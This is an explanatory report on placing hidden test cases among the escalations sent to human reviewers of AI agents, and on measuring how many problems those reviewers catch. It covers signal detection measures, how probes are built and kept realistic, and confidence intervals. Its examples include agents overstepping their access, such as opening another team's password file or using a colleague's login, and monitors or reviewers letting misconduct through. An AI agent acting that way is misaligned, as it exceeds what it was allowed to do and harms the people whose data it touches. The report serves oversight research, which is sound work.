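# Hidden Test Cases for Measuring the Human Reviewers of AI Systems

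## What hidden test cases measure in the human review of AI

A hidden test case, or *probe*, is a made-up case with a known right answer that an organisation places in a reviewer's ordinary work without marking it as a test. A *reviewer* here is a person who judges the output or actions of an AI system and can approve, block or report them. Because the organisation knows which probes contain a problem, it can count how many of those the reviewers catch, and so estimate how many real problems they catch. (AI researchers also use the word "probe" for a tool that reads a model's internal activity, which is unrelated.)

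Laws and companies rely heavily on this kind of human checking. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn that a poor design can create an illusion of human control. They describe error detection as one form of effective oversight. It depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them, and whether the available interventions work. Probes test whether the overseer finds an error that a careful reader could have found.

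### One case in a reviewer's day

Suppose a software company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out many-step tasks largely on its own, to fix bugs in its billing system. A log records every command the agent runs. A second AI system, called an *AI monitor*, reads the log and flags anything that looks harmful. The agent, told to fix a failing test, opens another team's password file. The monitor flags the action and sends it to a human reviewer for a decision. A case that reaches a reviewer this way, from a monitor or from another person, is called an *escalation*.

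The reviewer sees the original task, an extract from the log and the monitor's two-line summary. The agent may have needed the password because the test connects to the other team's database, in which case the reviewer approves and the agent carries on. If nothing in the task called for the password, the right decision is to block the agent and report the case. The decision takes two minutes. Sixty more escalations are waiting, and nearly all of them will turn out harmless.

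Work like this wears down attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop looking closely at them. It also describes *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. In the example, a reviewer could accept the monitor's conclusion just because its summary ends "probably routine". The paper is mainly about people who use an agent for their own work and approve its steps as they go. A dedicated reviewer has less reason to hurry the agent along but probably also knows less about each task, so it is hard to say which of the two would miss more.

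### Why approval and override rates do not show misses

The obvious measure is the approval rate, which the company can calculate from its records of the reviewers' decisions. If three reviewers each decide 1,000 escalations, approving 990 and blocking 10, all three have an approval rate of 99%.

| Reviewer | Real problems in the queue | Problems blocked | Problems approved | Harmless cases blocked |
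| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Reviewer A oversees a very good AI system and made no mistakes. Reviewer B let through four out of every five problems. Reviewer C blocked ten cases, but the choices were no better than random. If the company investigates every blocked case, it will discover that all ten of C's were harmless. It still cannot tell A from B, because they differ only in the cases they approved, which nobody has checked again.

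The override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the machine's recommendation, has the same defect. A low rate could mean that the machine is accurate or that the reviewer agrees with everything. A high rate does not prove that the reviewer is careful either, since they may be overruling correct recommendations. Time per case is a little more informative at the extremes, because nobody can read a forty-page log in five seconds. But an experienced reviewer can dismiss a familiar harmless pattern very quickly, and a distracted one can leave a case open for ten minutes without reading it. Even a reliable sign that a reviewer is not reading would not show how many problems they missed.

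When a reviewer wrongly blocks something, the mistake usually comes to light because somebody wanted the work done and complains. A wrong approval looks the same as a right one until harm appears, and some harm is never traced back to the approval. The company could ask a second person to re-read a sample of approved cases, which helps when misses are common. But if one approved case in a thousand hides a problem, the second reader has to read about a thousand cases to come across one, and may miss it for the same reason the first reader did.

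### Hits, misses and false alarms

The terms for measuring reviewers come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people who look for faint signals in noise. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) describes the theory's four possible outcomes. Reporting a signal that is present is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a signal that is absent is a false alarm, and reporting nothing when there is no signal is a correct rejection.

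The *detection rate* (or hit rate) is the share of harmful or faulty probes that reviewers catch, and the *miss rate* is the share they miss. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that they wrongly report as harmful or faulty. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who blocks everything catches every problem. A useful set of probes therefore includes harmless cases too.

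The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* explains that an observer can miss a signal for either of two reasons. The observer may be unable to tell it from noise, or may notice something but not report it because the evidence falls short of the level he or she requires. Psychologists call the ability to tell signal from noise *sensitivity* and the willingness to report the *criterion*. A reviewer who cannot recognise a dangerous command needs training, while one who recognises it and lets it pass may need different instructions or an easier way to report it.

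How often problems occur affects where a sensible person sets the criterion. *Prevalence* is the share of cases in the queue that really contain a problem. Gawron gives the formula for the best threshold, which in the terms of AI review reads:

threshold = [P(harmless) ÷ P(harmful)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

The threshold is how many times likelier the evidence must be in a harmful case than in a harmless one before reporting is worthwhile. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half the cases are harmful and 99 when one in a hundred is. Some of the *low-prevalence effect*, the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare, may therefore be a reasonable adjustment. But when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it often would with an AI agent that has access to passwords,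 a reviewer who adjusts for rarity and not for the stakes will miss too many harmful cases.

### What a known answer adds

Suppose the software company places 40 harmful probes among its escalations over a month, and the reviewers block or report 28. The company has learned, without waiting for an accident, that their detection rate on those probes is 70%. The probes would also distinguish reviewers A and B, which the log could not do. A should catch nearly all the probes and B about one in five, if the probes are about as hard to spot as the real problems.

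A detection rate measures how well reviewers catch the probes, and it applies to real problems only as far as the probes resemble them. If the company's probes all involve stolen passwords, a good score is little evidence that the reviewers would notice an agent that quietly weakens a safety test.

The result also depends on where the probe enters. A probe placed directly in the reviewer's queue tests only the reviewer, whereas real misconduct reaches the queue only if the monitor flags it. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful actions, every flag reaches a person, and people catch 70% of what they see, the two together catch 56%. The combined figure may be far lower where people see only a fraction of the flags. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, people review about 50 of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, according to figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*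 (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). A company that wants to test the whole chain has to insert its probe before the monitor.

Probes can also change the behaviour they measure. Adding harmful cases to the queue raises the prevalence that reviewers experience, which alone may make them more likely to report. Organisations draw their probes from a stock of cases called the *probe library*. If they reuse a case, reviewers who have seen it before or heard about it from a colleague can answer correctly without detecting anything. This *memorisation* raises the detection rate without any increase in vigilance.

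### How much the reviewers know

An organisation can hide its tests from staff to different degrees, and the degree of secrecy affects what a detection rate means.

In a covert programme, staff do not know that tests exist. In a disclosed programme, they know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. In an announced test, they know which cases are tests, as in an examination. An *unannounced test* is one in which staff do not know which case is the test, so the term covers both covert and disclosed programmes.

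Most real programmes are disclosed to the people being tested. Airport screeners know that their machines sometimes show them fictional threats. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, describes the same arrangement for debugging. Known errors are planted in a program before a programmer debugs it, and the programmer does not know how many there are or which they are. Complete secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a manager who discusses a missed probe with the reviewer reveals that the programme exists.

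Hidden test cases come closest to measuring how reviewers perform on an ordinary day, whereas an announced test measures what they can do when they are trying. If the same people catch 90% of problems in an announced test and 60% of equally hard ones in a hidden test, more training in what to look for is unlikely to close the gap, and the company would do better to look at workload and attention.

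Disclosed programmes are harder to interpret because of the *observer effect*, in which people change their behaviour because they know or suspect they are being watched or tested. Reviewers who think any case might be a test may read every case more carefully. If the programme runs all year, this distorts the results less than one might expect, because the extra care is then part of normal working conditions and real cases benefit too. That benefit disappears if reviewers learn to tell tests from real cases, because they can then take extra care only with the tests.

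### From radar screens to AI agents

The idea goes back to the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed blips more often the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his laboratory version of the task, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Later experiments found that people detect a larger share of signals when the signals are more frequent. The same difficulty arises in factory inspection and other jobs that consist of waiting for something rare.

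One remedy was to add artificial signals. In *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, Reece (1973) reviewed experiments from the 1950s and 1960s and found that this generally improved detection, with exceptions. In one 1965 experiment, adding a few artificial signals steadied performance, but adding many made the decline worse.

Many of these artificial signals were not probes as this report uses the term. They looked or sounded different from the real ones and were meant to keep a bored observer stimulated. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, tried such "false signals" in one of fourteen experiments for the US Army. About 600 National Guard trainees took part in the series, watching a ring of lamps that lit up in turn and pressing a button whenever a lamp failed to light. The three most effective aids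 were working with a partner, taking spaced rest breaks, and having an officer supervise the watch; false signals were not among them. The benefit of supervision is an early sign of the observer effect, though watching lamps is very different from reading an agent's log, and the benefit may not be the same size there. Gawron also has a reservation about false signals, which she compares to crying wolf.

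Software engineers adapted the inserted signal for measurement. In 1971 Gerald Weinberg described a system that would plant random errors in a program and hide their location from the programmer. The rate at which the programmer found these errors would indicate the rate at which he was finding the unknown ones. Weinberg took the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system that used a similar technique to keep its radar operators alert. H. D. Mills proposed planting errors to estimate how many faults a program still contained. The 1977 Air Force report works out the statistics of Mills's proposal. Its simplest model assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, but programmers' general impression was that some are found at once and others are consistently hard to find. If the planted errors were the easy kind, the results would overstate a programmer's ability to find errors.

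Airports later made inserted tests part of daily work through *threat image projection* (TIP), software that inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images that screeners are inspecting. The proposal to use probes on people who review AI systems is more recent, and few trials of it have been published, so most of the evidence still comes from older settings. That evidence only partly applies to AI review, because a screener looks for a shape in a picture, while a reviewer of an AI agent has to read a sequence of actions and decide whether the task justified them. A convincing probe for the reviewer therefore needs a plausible task and a log in which every step fits.

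## How to build a test case that looks like a real escalation

Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, has planted failures in real agent logs to find out what Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no comparable published test of the people who handle the monitors' flags. *Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure that reviewers' input is meaningful, but it doesn't explain how to design one. A company that wants to run hidden tests of its reviewers currently has to borrow methods, mostly from researchers who build realistic tests for AI models.

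Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer has an AI purchasing agent that matches invoices to orders and pays the suppliers. An AI monitor flags unusual payments, and five reviewers decide the 400 escalations a week. The company wants to know whether the reviewers would notice if the agent paid the wrong supplier. A small team that includes none of the reviewers should build and run the test. In TIBER-EU, a European framework for simulated cyberattacks on financial firms, this team is called the control team. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) makes it responsible for planning, risk management and communication.

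### 1. Choose which failures to test

The team starts with what has already gone wrong. It will find more of these failures in the manufacturer's own refund requests, supplier complaints and corrected payments than in public incident databases, though even the manufacturer's records leave out failures that nobody noticed. Public databases are a poor guide because they mostly record harm that has become public. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the subtler failures, which companies discover internally, rarely reach them.

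A second list therefore covers failures that people fear but have not yet seen. Research on AI agents can suggest some. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) puts coding agents in a situation where their own login fails and a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. The equivalent failure for a purchasing agent would be charging an order to another department's budget.

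The team then groups both lists into types of fault. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends covering every type that matters and reporting results for each one, since a checker can be good at one and poor at another. The manufacturer might choose wrong supplier, duplicate payment, wrong quantity, payment before delivery, and purchases outside the agent's authority. Each type needs easy and hard cases. For wrong supplier, an easy case is a payment to a catering firm for steel bolts, and a hard one is a payment to a company whose name differs from the right supplier's by a single word.

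Each probe should contain only one fault, so that a miss points to a particular weakness. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) follows this rule in a test of AI agents on financial audits, using 100 synthetic sets of documents with exactly one planted error each and 20 clean ones. That proportion suits a test of software, but human reviewers would soon notice that five cases in six were faulty.

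### 2. Choose where the case comes from

A *replay* is a real case shown again. If the agent paid the wrong supplier last year, the file is authentic, including its typing errors. But there will be few such files, and reviewers may remember them. The errors may also be easier to spot than the ones that got through, because somebody caught them the first time.

An *edited* case starts from a real, harmless escalation. Suppose that in March the agent paid €8,400 to Harlow Fasteners, and the monitor flagged the payment because it was twice the usual amount. The team changes the payee to Harlow Fittings, an invented company, and leaves the order and the delivery note unchanged. Very small edits can be enough. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in descriptions of machine-learning experiments, typically changing 2% of a text of about 1,050 words. The risk is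 that the edit creates an unintended inconsistency elsewhere in the file. If the agent still thanks Harlow Fasteners in its closing note, a reviewer who notices the mismatch there has found an editing mistake, not the planted fault.

When a fault occurs halfway through a long log, everything after it has to follow from it. Lim and Neo solved this by cutting real coding sessions at a natural break and having a second AI model play the user and the computer while the agent under test carried on. In comparisons with other real sessions, an AI judge picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, the untouched originals 43% of the time, and scenarios built from scratch only 29% of the time. People reading purchase records may notice different things from an AI judge reading code, but starting from real records should still help because less of the case has to be faked.

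A *wholly synthetic* case can show a failure that has never happened, and it contains nobody's personal data, but it is the hardest kind to make convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models judged ordinary simulated transcripts more realistic than real ones in only 1% to 14% of comparisons, depending on the model. The manufacturer could make its case more realistic by running its actual agent in a copy of the purchasing system, so that at least the agent's part of the log is genuine.

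For most probes, editing is the best compromise. A few replays are still worth including to check whether the planted faults are about as hard to find as the agent's own. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the agent's own faults by the miss rate on planted ones. If reviewers miss 45% of replayed faults and 30% of planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the detection rate on planted faults overstates how well reviewers catch the agent's own.

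### 3. Fix the right answer

Before a probe goes into the queue, the team writes down the correct decision, the fault, and where in the file a reviewer could see it. If a letter in the file says that Harlow Fittings has taken over Harlow Fasteners, for example, the payment is correct and the probe is worthless. Ebadian and colleagues had AI models check that each edit made a real difference, that a reader could find the flaw from the text alone, and that no odd wording gave it away. Human experts then examined a sample and judged only about 86% of the cases valid. If 14% of the probes a company labeled harmful were actually harmless, a perfect reviewer would appear to miss about one in seven.

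In a replay, the original reviewer's decision may have been wrong, so it cannot serve as the right answer. Reid and colleagues recommend establishing the right answer with enough time and resources, then comparing it with what people catch under their normal workload. At the manufacturer, two accountants with access to bank records and no time limit could each examine the file without knowing the original decision or each other's view. If they disagreed, a third would decide, and the team would drop the case if it still looked arguable.

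Reviewers may reasonably disagree about many cases. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), an AI model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and labeled 125 actions by coding agents as each one. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more than this, or less. Either way, a test case is easier to defend if it uses a payment that breaks a written rule rather than one that merely looks unwise.

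The team must also decide what counts as a catch. A reviewer might block the Harlow payment because €8,400 seems a lot, without noticing the payee. If reviewers give a one-line reason for every decision, the team can compare each reason with the written description of the fault. It can then count separately how many reviewers blocked the payment and how many found the error.

### 4. Match everything the reviewer sees

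Reviewers rarely judge a single document. At OpenAI, they see the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A test case with no history would immediately stand out to them.

For the Harlow probe, the team moves every date forward by the same whole number of weeks, so that the intervals stay the same and the payment still falls on a Tuesday, when the company pays its bills. The case number has to fit the current sequence. Harlow Fittings needs a supplier record with some past orders, because a careful reviewer will look it up. The file should be about as long as the real files around it, and the full set of probes should have the same mix of low, medium and high severity ratings as the real queue.

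The team should produce the summary by running the monitor on the edited log. If the summary mentions the mismatched payee, that hint should stay in, because reviewers would see the same hint with a real error of this kind. If the monitor no longer flags the case, a real one like it wouldn't reach reviewers, so the case belongs in a test of the monitor.

The agent's text should likewise come from the model the company currently uses. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether transcripts of real use came from a test. Differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in the judges' answers, and the effect remained even when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. Old logs may therefore start to look out of place when the manufacturer upgrades its agent, and the team will have to rebuild part of its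 library.

A test case can also look fake because it is too tidy. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *OSynth*, used AI to create fictional business meetings and found that the first drafts had neat storylines, perfect turn-taking and few loose ends. Real purchasing files contain failed logins and unanswered emails, which is another reason to start from a real file and keep its mess. Rewriting a case to make it more realistic can also remove the fault. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had AI models repeatedly revise simulated tests to make them more lifelike, the tests drifted away from the behaviour they were meant to examine. The team building the test cases therefore has to check the right answer again after every revision.

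### 5. Check that nobody can pick out the probes

The people who built a probe are bad judges of whether it looks real. Former reviewers, or accountants from another site, can test it by trying to tell probes from real cases in a mixed set. The real cases must include some genuine problems, or the sorters can label every faulty file a probe. Lim and Neo took the same precaution with their AI judge, and 10 of their 30 real comparison sessions contained misbehaviour.

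Porada and colleagues ran such a test with 24 people, who saw pairs of short meeting excerpts and had to say which one was synthetic. The participants picked out crude fakes 79.6% of the time and carefully revised ones 56.3% of the time, both above the 50% expected from guessing. If they recognised some fakes with certainty and guessed the rest, they recognised about 59% of the crude fakes and 13% of the revised ones.

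Reviewers who recognise probes as tests can inflate the measured detection rate. Suppose they catch 60% of wrong payments, but catch every harmful probe they recognise. Recognising 13% of the probes would raise the measured rate to 65%, and recognising 59% would raise it to 84%. Fewer probes will stand out at first to reviewers in a busy queue, because they are not looking for fakes and have no real case beside the probe to compare it with. But they see far more cases over a year than the sorters do in an afternoon, so they may learn to spot the probes.

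A small sorting test proves little. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports one round in which a judge labelled 60 student reviews as real or synthetic and got 43% right. That was no better than chance, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% to 56%, which the paper describes as too wide to show that the two kinds were equivalent. If sorters get half right, the interval extends about 10 percentage points either way with 100 judgments and about 5 with 400. Ten people sorting 40 files each would provide 400. They should see as many different probes as possible, because ten judgments of one badly made file mostly repeat the same information.

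As a second check, the team can train a simple classifier, a program that learns to tell two groups apart, using only metadata such as file length, time of arrival, number of attachments and age of the supplier account. The team trains it on some of the cases and tests whether it can identify probes among the rest. If it does better than it does with randomly shuffled labels, one of the fields reveals which cases are probes. The leak can be as trivial as "admin" being listed as a case's creator. *Doppelganger*, a 2026 study in which people tried to tell real sound effects from synthetic copies, used meaningless filenames so that the browser would not reveal the answers.

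AI models can also read the whole file and guess whether it is a test. Given one test transcript and one real one, the judges in Li and colleagues' study would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Human reviewers are likely to be less strict, so a probe that an AI judge flags may still be usable. But a judge that passes every probe doesn't show that the probes are realistic, especially if it resembles the model that wrote them. Porada and colleagues found that a judge from the same model family as the writer accepted drafts after one revision, even though obvious signs of a test remained.

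The team should set its limit before the test, for example by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below 60%. If the probes fail, the team can use the sorters' reasons to decide what to repair, and it will need new sorters for the next round.

### 6. Add harmless probes

Harmless probes expose reviewers who block everything. They also keep reviewers who recognise a probe from inferring that it must be harmful, but only if the team makes the harmless probes the same way as the harmful ones. Otherwise, signs of editing would suggest that a case contains a fault.

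The best harmless probes look suspicious for the same reason as their harmful counterparts. Ghanem calls for matched controls without flaws, and the Harlow case has a natural one. Companies sometimes sell their unpaid invoices to a finance company, which then collects the money. In the harmless version, the agent pays Harlow's finance company, and the file contains a valid letter with instructions to do so. The payee differs from the name on the order, as in the harmful probe, but the payment is correct. A reviewer who blocks every mismatch without reading further will wrongly block this payment. Other harmless probes should look ordinary, or the team will learn only how reviewers handle difficult cases.

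### 7. Set the rate and randomise

More probes give a more precise result, but harmful probes also make problems more common among the cases reviewers see. Suppose 4 of the manufacturer's 400 weekly escalations contain a real problem.

| Probes added per week | Probes as a share of all cases | Share of all cases with a problem | Harmful probes in 13 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 1.0% | 0 |
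| 2 harmful, 2 harmless | 1.0% | 1.5% | 26 |
| 4 harmful, 4 harmless | 2.0% | 2.0% | 52 |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 4.8% | 3.3% | 130 |
| 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 9.1% | 5.5% | 260 |

Adding enough harmless probes to keep problems as rare as they were before testing is impractical. With 4 harmful probes, keeping the share of problems at 1% would take 396 harmless ones, which would double the reviewers' work. Four harmful and four harmless probes are a sensible start for the manufacturer. Each reviewer would then see about ten harmful probes a quarter, enough to estimate the group's performance roughly but not to rank individuals.

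Probes also use up attention that real cases need. Turan simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 50 cases. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it sent the best-performing smaller share. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the figures only illustrate the risk. Reid and colleagues advise setting a maximum load per reviewer, and probes should count towards it.

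Each time a real escalation arrives, the software can add a harmful probe with a probability of 1% and a harmless one with the same probability. This averages four of each a week, but the number of harmful probes will usually vary between one and eight, and finding one doesn't help a reviewer predict when the next will come. A fixed weekly quota would be a mistake, because a reviewer who has found four by Wednesday could relax until Monday. Probes go to whoever is next in line under the normal rules, on late shifts as well as early ones, except that nobody should receive an edited version of a case they decided.

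### 8. Make the case safe

After a reviewer's decision at OpenAI, a user can lose their account and any others they hold, and the company notifies the police when a threat to others looks imminent and credible. At the manufacturer, a reviewer who blocks a payment might freeze the supplier's account and stop the agent.

The software therefore keeps a list of probes that reviewers cannot see, and checks it before acting on any decision. If the case is a probe, the software records the decision, shows the usual confirmation and does nothing more. If the check fails, the software should treat the case as real, because unfreezing an account by mistake is a smaller problem than ignoring a reviewer who has caught a genuine wrong payment. The probe's payment must exist only on the review screen, not in the banking system. Harlow Fittings is an invented company because a false suspicion could damage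 a real supplier.

Software cannot stop a worried reviewer from phoning someone about a test case, so a member of the control team has to be on call during every shift. One contact in each of the legal, security and finance departments should know about the tests and call the team before calling the bank or the police. The team also needs the authority to end a test at any time.

Probes must not delay real cases. At six minutes each, eight probes a week take 48 minutes, which five people can fit in, and urgent real cases can always go first. The team keeps running probes when the queue gets long, because the detection rate would otherwise leave out the busiest hours, when reviewers may well miss the most. After each test, the team removes the probes from the company's payment statistics and from any data it uses to train the monitor or the agent.

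### 9. Decide when to tell the reviewer

Telling reviewers immediately that a case was a test is best for training, because they still remember what they looked at and why. It also stops them from investigating a payment that never happened. But every disclosure shows them what a test case looks like, and they will probably tell colleagues.

Waiting is better for measurement. The manufacturer could hold a session at the end of each month for the control team and the reviewers to go through the files together. TIBER-EU has a version of this called purple teaming. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes it as joint work between the attackers and the defenders, either during the test or in its closing phase. Purple teaming is now mandatory, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*. The one-line reason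 is useful here too, because by the end of the month a reviewer may have forgotten why they approved the Harlow payment. The control team has to keep any probes it intends to use again out of the session.

Never telling reviewers which cases were probes keeps the probes secret longest, but reviewers then learn nothing from their mistakes. Someone who reported a serious error and never heard what came of it may also be slower to report the next one. *EC Regulation 2015/1998*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2015, requires that airport X-ray screeners receive the results of their regular image tests. The manufacturer should therefore disclose probes monthly, and immediately whenever a reviewer starts to act on one outside the review system.

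## What a detection rate can show, and with how many cases

Over a quarter of testing, the manufacturer's control team randomly inserted 50 harmful probes, close to the expected 52, and the reviewers caught 41. That is a detection rate of 82%, but another 50 probes of the same kind might easily have given 76% or 88%.

### How precise the rate is

A 95% confidence interval shows which long-run rates are compatible with a result. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true rate about 19 times in 20. For 41 catches out of 50, the range is about 69% to 90%, according to the Wilson formula:

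[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of probes, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 71% to 93% here. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that its accuracy is erratic. With 100 cases, its "95%" interval contains the true rate 95.2% of the time if that rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. They recommend the Wilson interval or a similar one for 40 cases or fewer. For larger samples, they prefer adding two successes and two failures before applying the textbook formula. This turns the manufacturer's result into 43 out of 54, which again gives 69% to 90%.

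| Harmful probes | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 41 | 69% to 90% |
| 100 | 82 | 73% to 88% |
| 200 | 164 | 76% to 87% |
| 400 | 328 | 78% to 85% |

The textbook formula fails on a perfect score because it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that a reviewer who has missed nothing so far never will. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) describe the same mistake among surgeons who reported no complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They divide 3 by the number of cases to get the upper 95% limit when there are more than 30 cases. If reviewers catch all 60 probes, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 probes without a miss, or about 75 weeks at four a week.

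### How many probes it takes to notice a decline

Suppose the reviewers' true detection rate falls from 85% to 70%, so that they miss twice as many problems as before. The team wants an 80% chance of noticing (statisticians call this 80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when nothing has changed. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a formula for the number of cases needed in each period:

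n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 85% to 70%, the formula gives 118 probes in each period, before and after the change. Each period would last about 24 weeks at five harmful probes a week, or about 30 at the manufacturer's four. A slightly different formula in Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), *Statistical primer*, gives 121. They also point out that halving the difference quadruples the sample. Here the increase is a little smaller, and detecting a fall from 85% to 77.5% takes about 420 probes in each period.

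A large drop is much easier to see. Detecting a fall from 85% to 55% takes only 33 probes in each period. With the manufacturer's 50 probes a quarter, the rate has to drop by about 24 percentage points for the team to have an 80% chance of noticing it from one quarter to the next.

These figures assume that each result is independent of the others. If the team had made only ten probes and shown each to all five reviewers, it would also have 50 results, but one poorly hidden fault would produce five catches. Gan warns that clustered data reduce the effective sample size. If results on the same probe have a correlation of 0.3, those 50 results give about as much information as 23 independent ones.

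### Scoring teams and individuals

Suppose all five reviewers are equally good and catch 82% of harmful probes in the long run. If each gets ten of these probes in a quarter, there is a 37% chance that at least one reviewer will catch six or fewer, and a 52% chance that at least one will catch all ten. A manager could easily send the first to remedial training and praise the second when they differed only in luck.

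Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 85% of probes from one who catches 70% takes the same 118 probes each, or almost three years at ten a quarter. The agent, the probes and probably the reviewers will have changed by then, so the team should report a rate for the group and keep individual results for feedback. Even one missed payment is enough for a useful conversation. Only very poor individual scores mean much on their own. A reviewer whose true detection rate is 82% would catch two or fewer out of ten in fewer than one in 20,000 quarters, so the team should promptly investigate a score that low.

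### Skill and readiness to report

Even a precise detection rate can mislead if nobody looks at the false alarms. *Sensitivity* and *criterion*, the terms from signal detection theory for telling a problem from a harmless case and for how much evidence a person needs before reporting, both have a standard measure. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The usual formulas are:

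d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0, and a higher d′ means the reviewer discriminates better. The value of c is positive if the reviewer is reluctant to report and negative if they report readily.

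Suppose the manufacturer has collected enough probes over several years to know the rates of three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Harmful probes caught | Harmless probes blocked | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | 82% | 5% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Paul | 82% | 40% | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Mara | 59% | 1% | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Ines and Paul have the same detection rate, but Paul gets his by blocking almost anything odd. If they treat real cases like the probes, Paul blocks about 32 harmless payments among his 80 escalations a week, and Ines blocks four. Paul needs training. Mara has the lowest detection rate of the three, but her d′ is as high as Ines's. She probably recognises many of the faults she lets through but doesn't think they justify stopping a payment, so she needs clearer instructions.

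*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, counts holding or canceling an action that breaks no written rule as a false alarm. The right response in that case is to raise the matter with the person whose decision it is. The manufacturer could likewise record questions to the purchasing department separately from blocks.

The two measures also help explain why a rate has changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers two effects that a more elaborate record of an AI's steps might have. It could make errors harder to notice, which would lower d′, or it could invite more doubt, which would shift the criterion towards rejection. In the second case, the detection rate could rise without any gain in skill, and only the results on harmless probes would reveal this. The study used language models as overseers, and people may react to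 long logs differently.

Small samples are a problem for d′ too. If a reviewer catches every harmful probe and blocks no harmless one, d′ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds half a case to each count, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11. With this correction, a reviewer with a perfect record has a d′ of 3.4 after ten probes of each kind and 4.7 after fifty of each. The team should therefore compare d′ only between reviewers who have seen similar numbers of probes.

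There is a deeper problem with d′. It assumes that harmful cases vary no more than harmless ones in how suspicious they look. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 professional airport screeners judge simulated X-ray images under normal instructions and under instructions to report more readily. Their d′ fell when they reported more readily, although a valid measure of skill should have stayed the same. A related measure did stay the same:

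dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(detection rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

The number s allows for the greater variety among harmful cases. It was about 0.6 in earlier studies and 0.5 in a second experiment with 124 screeners. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting dₐ with s = 0.5 alongside d′. With s = 0.5, dₐ is 2.2 for Ines, 1.8 for Mara and 1.3 for Paul, so Ines and Mara are no longer equal.

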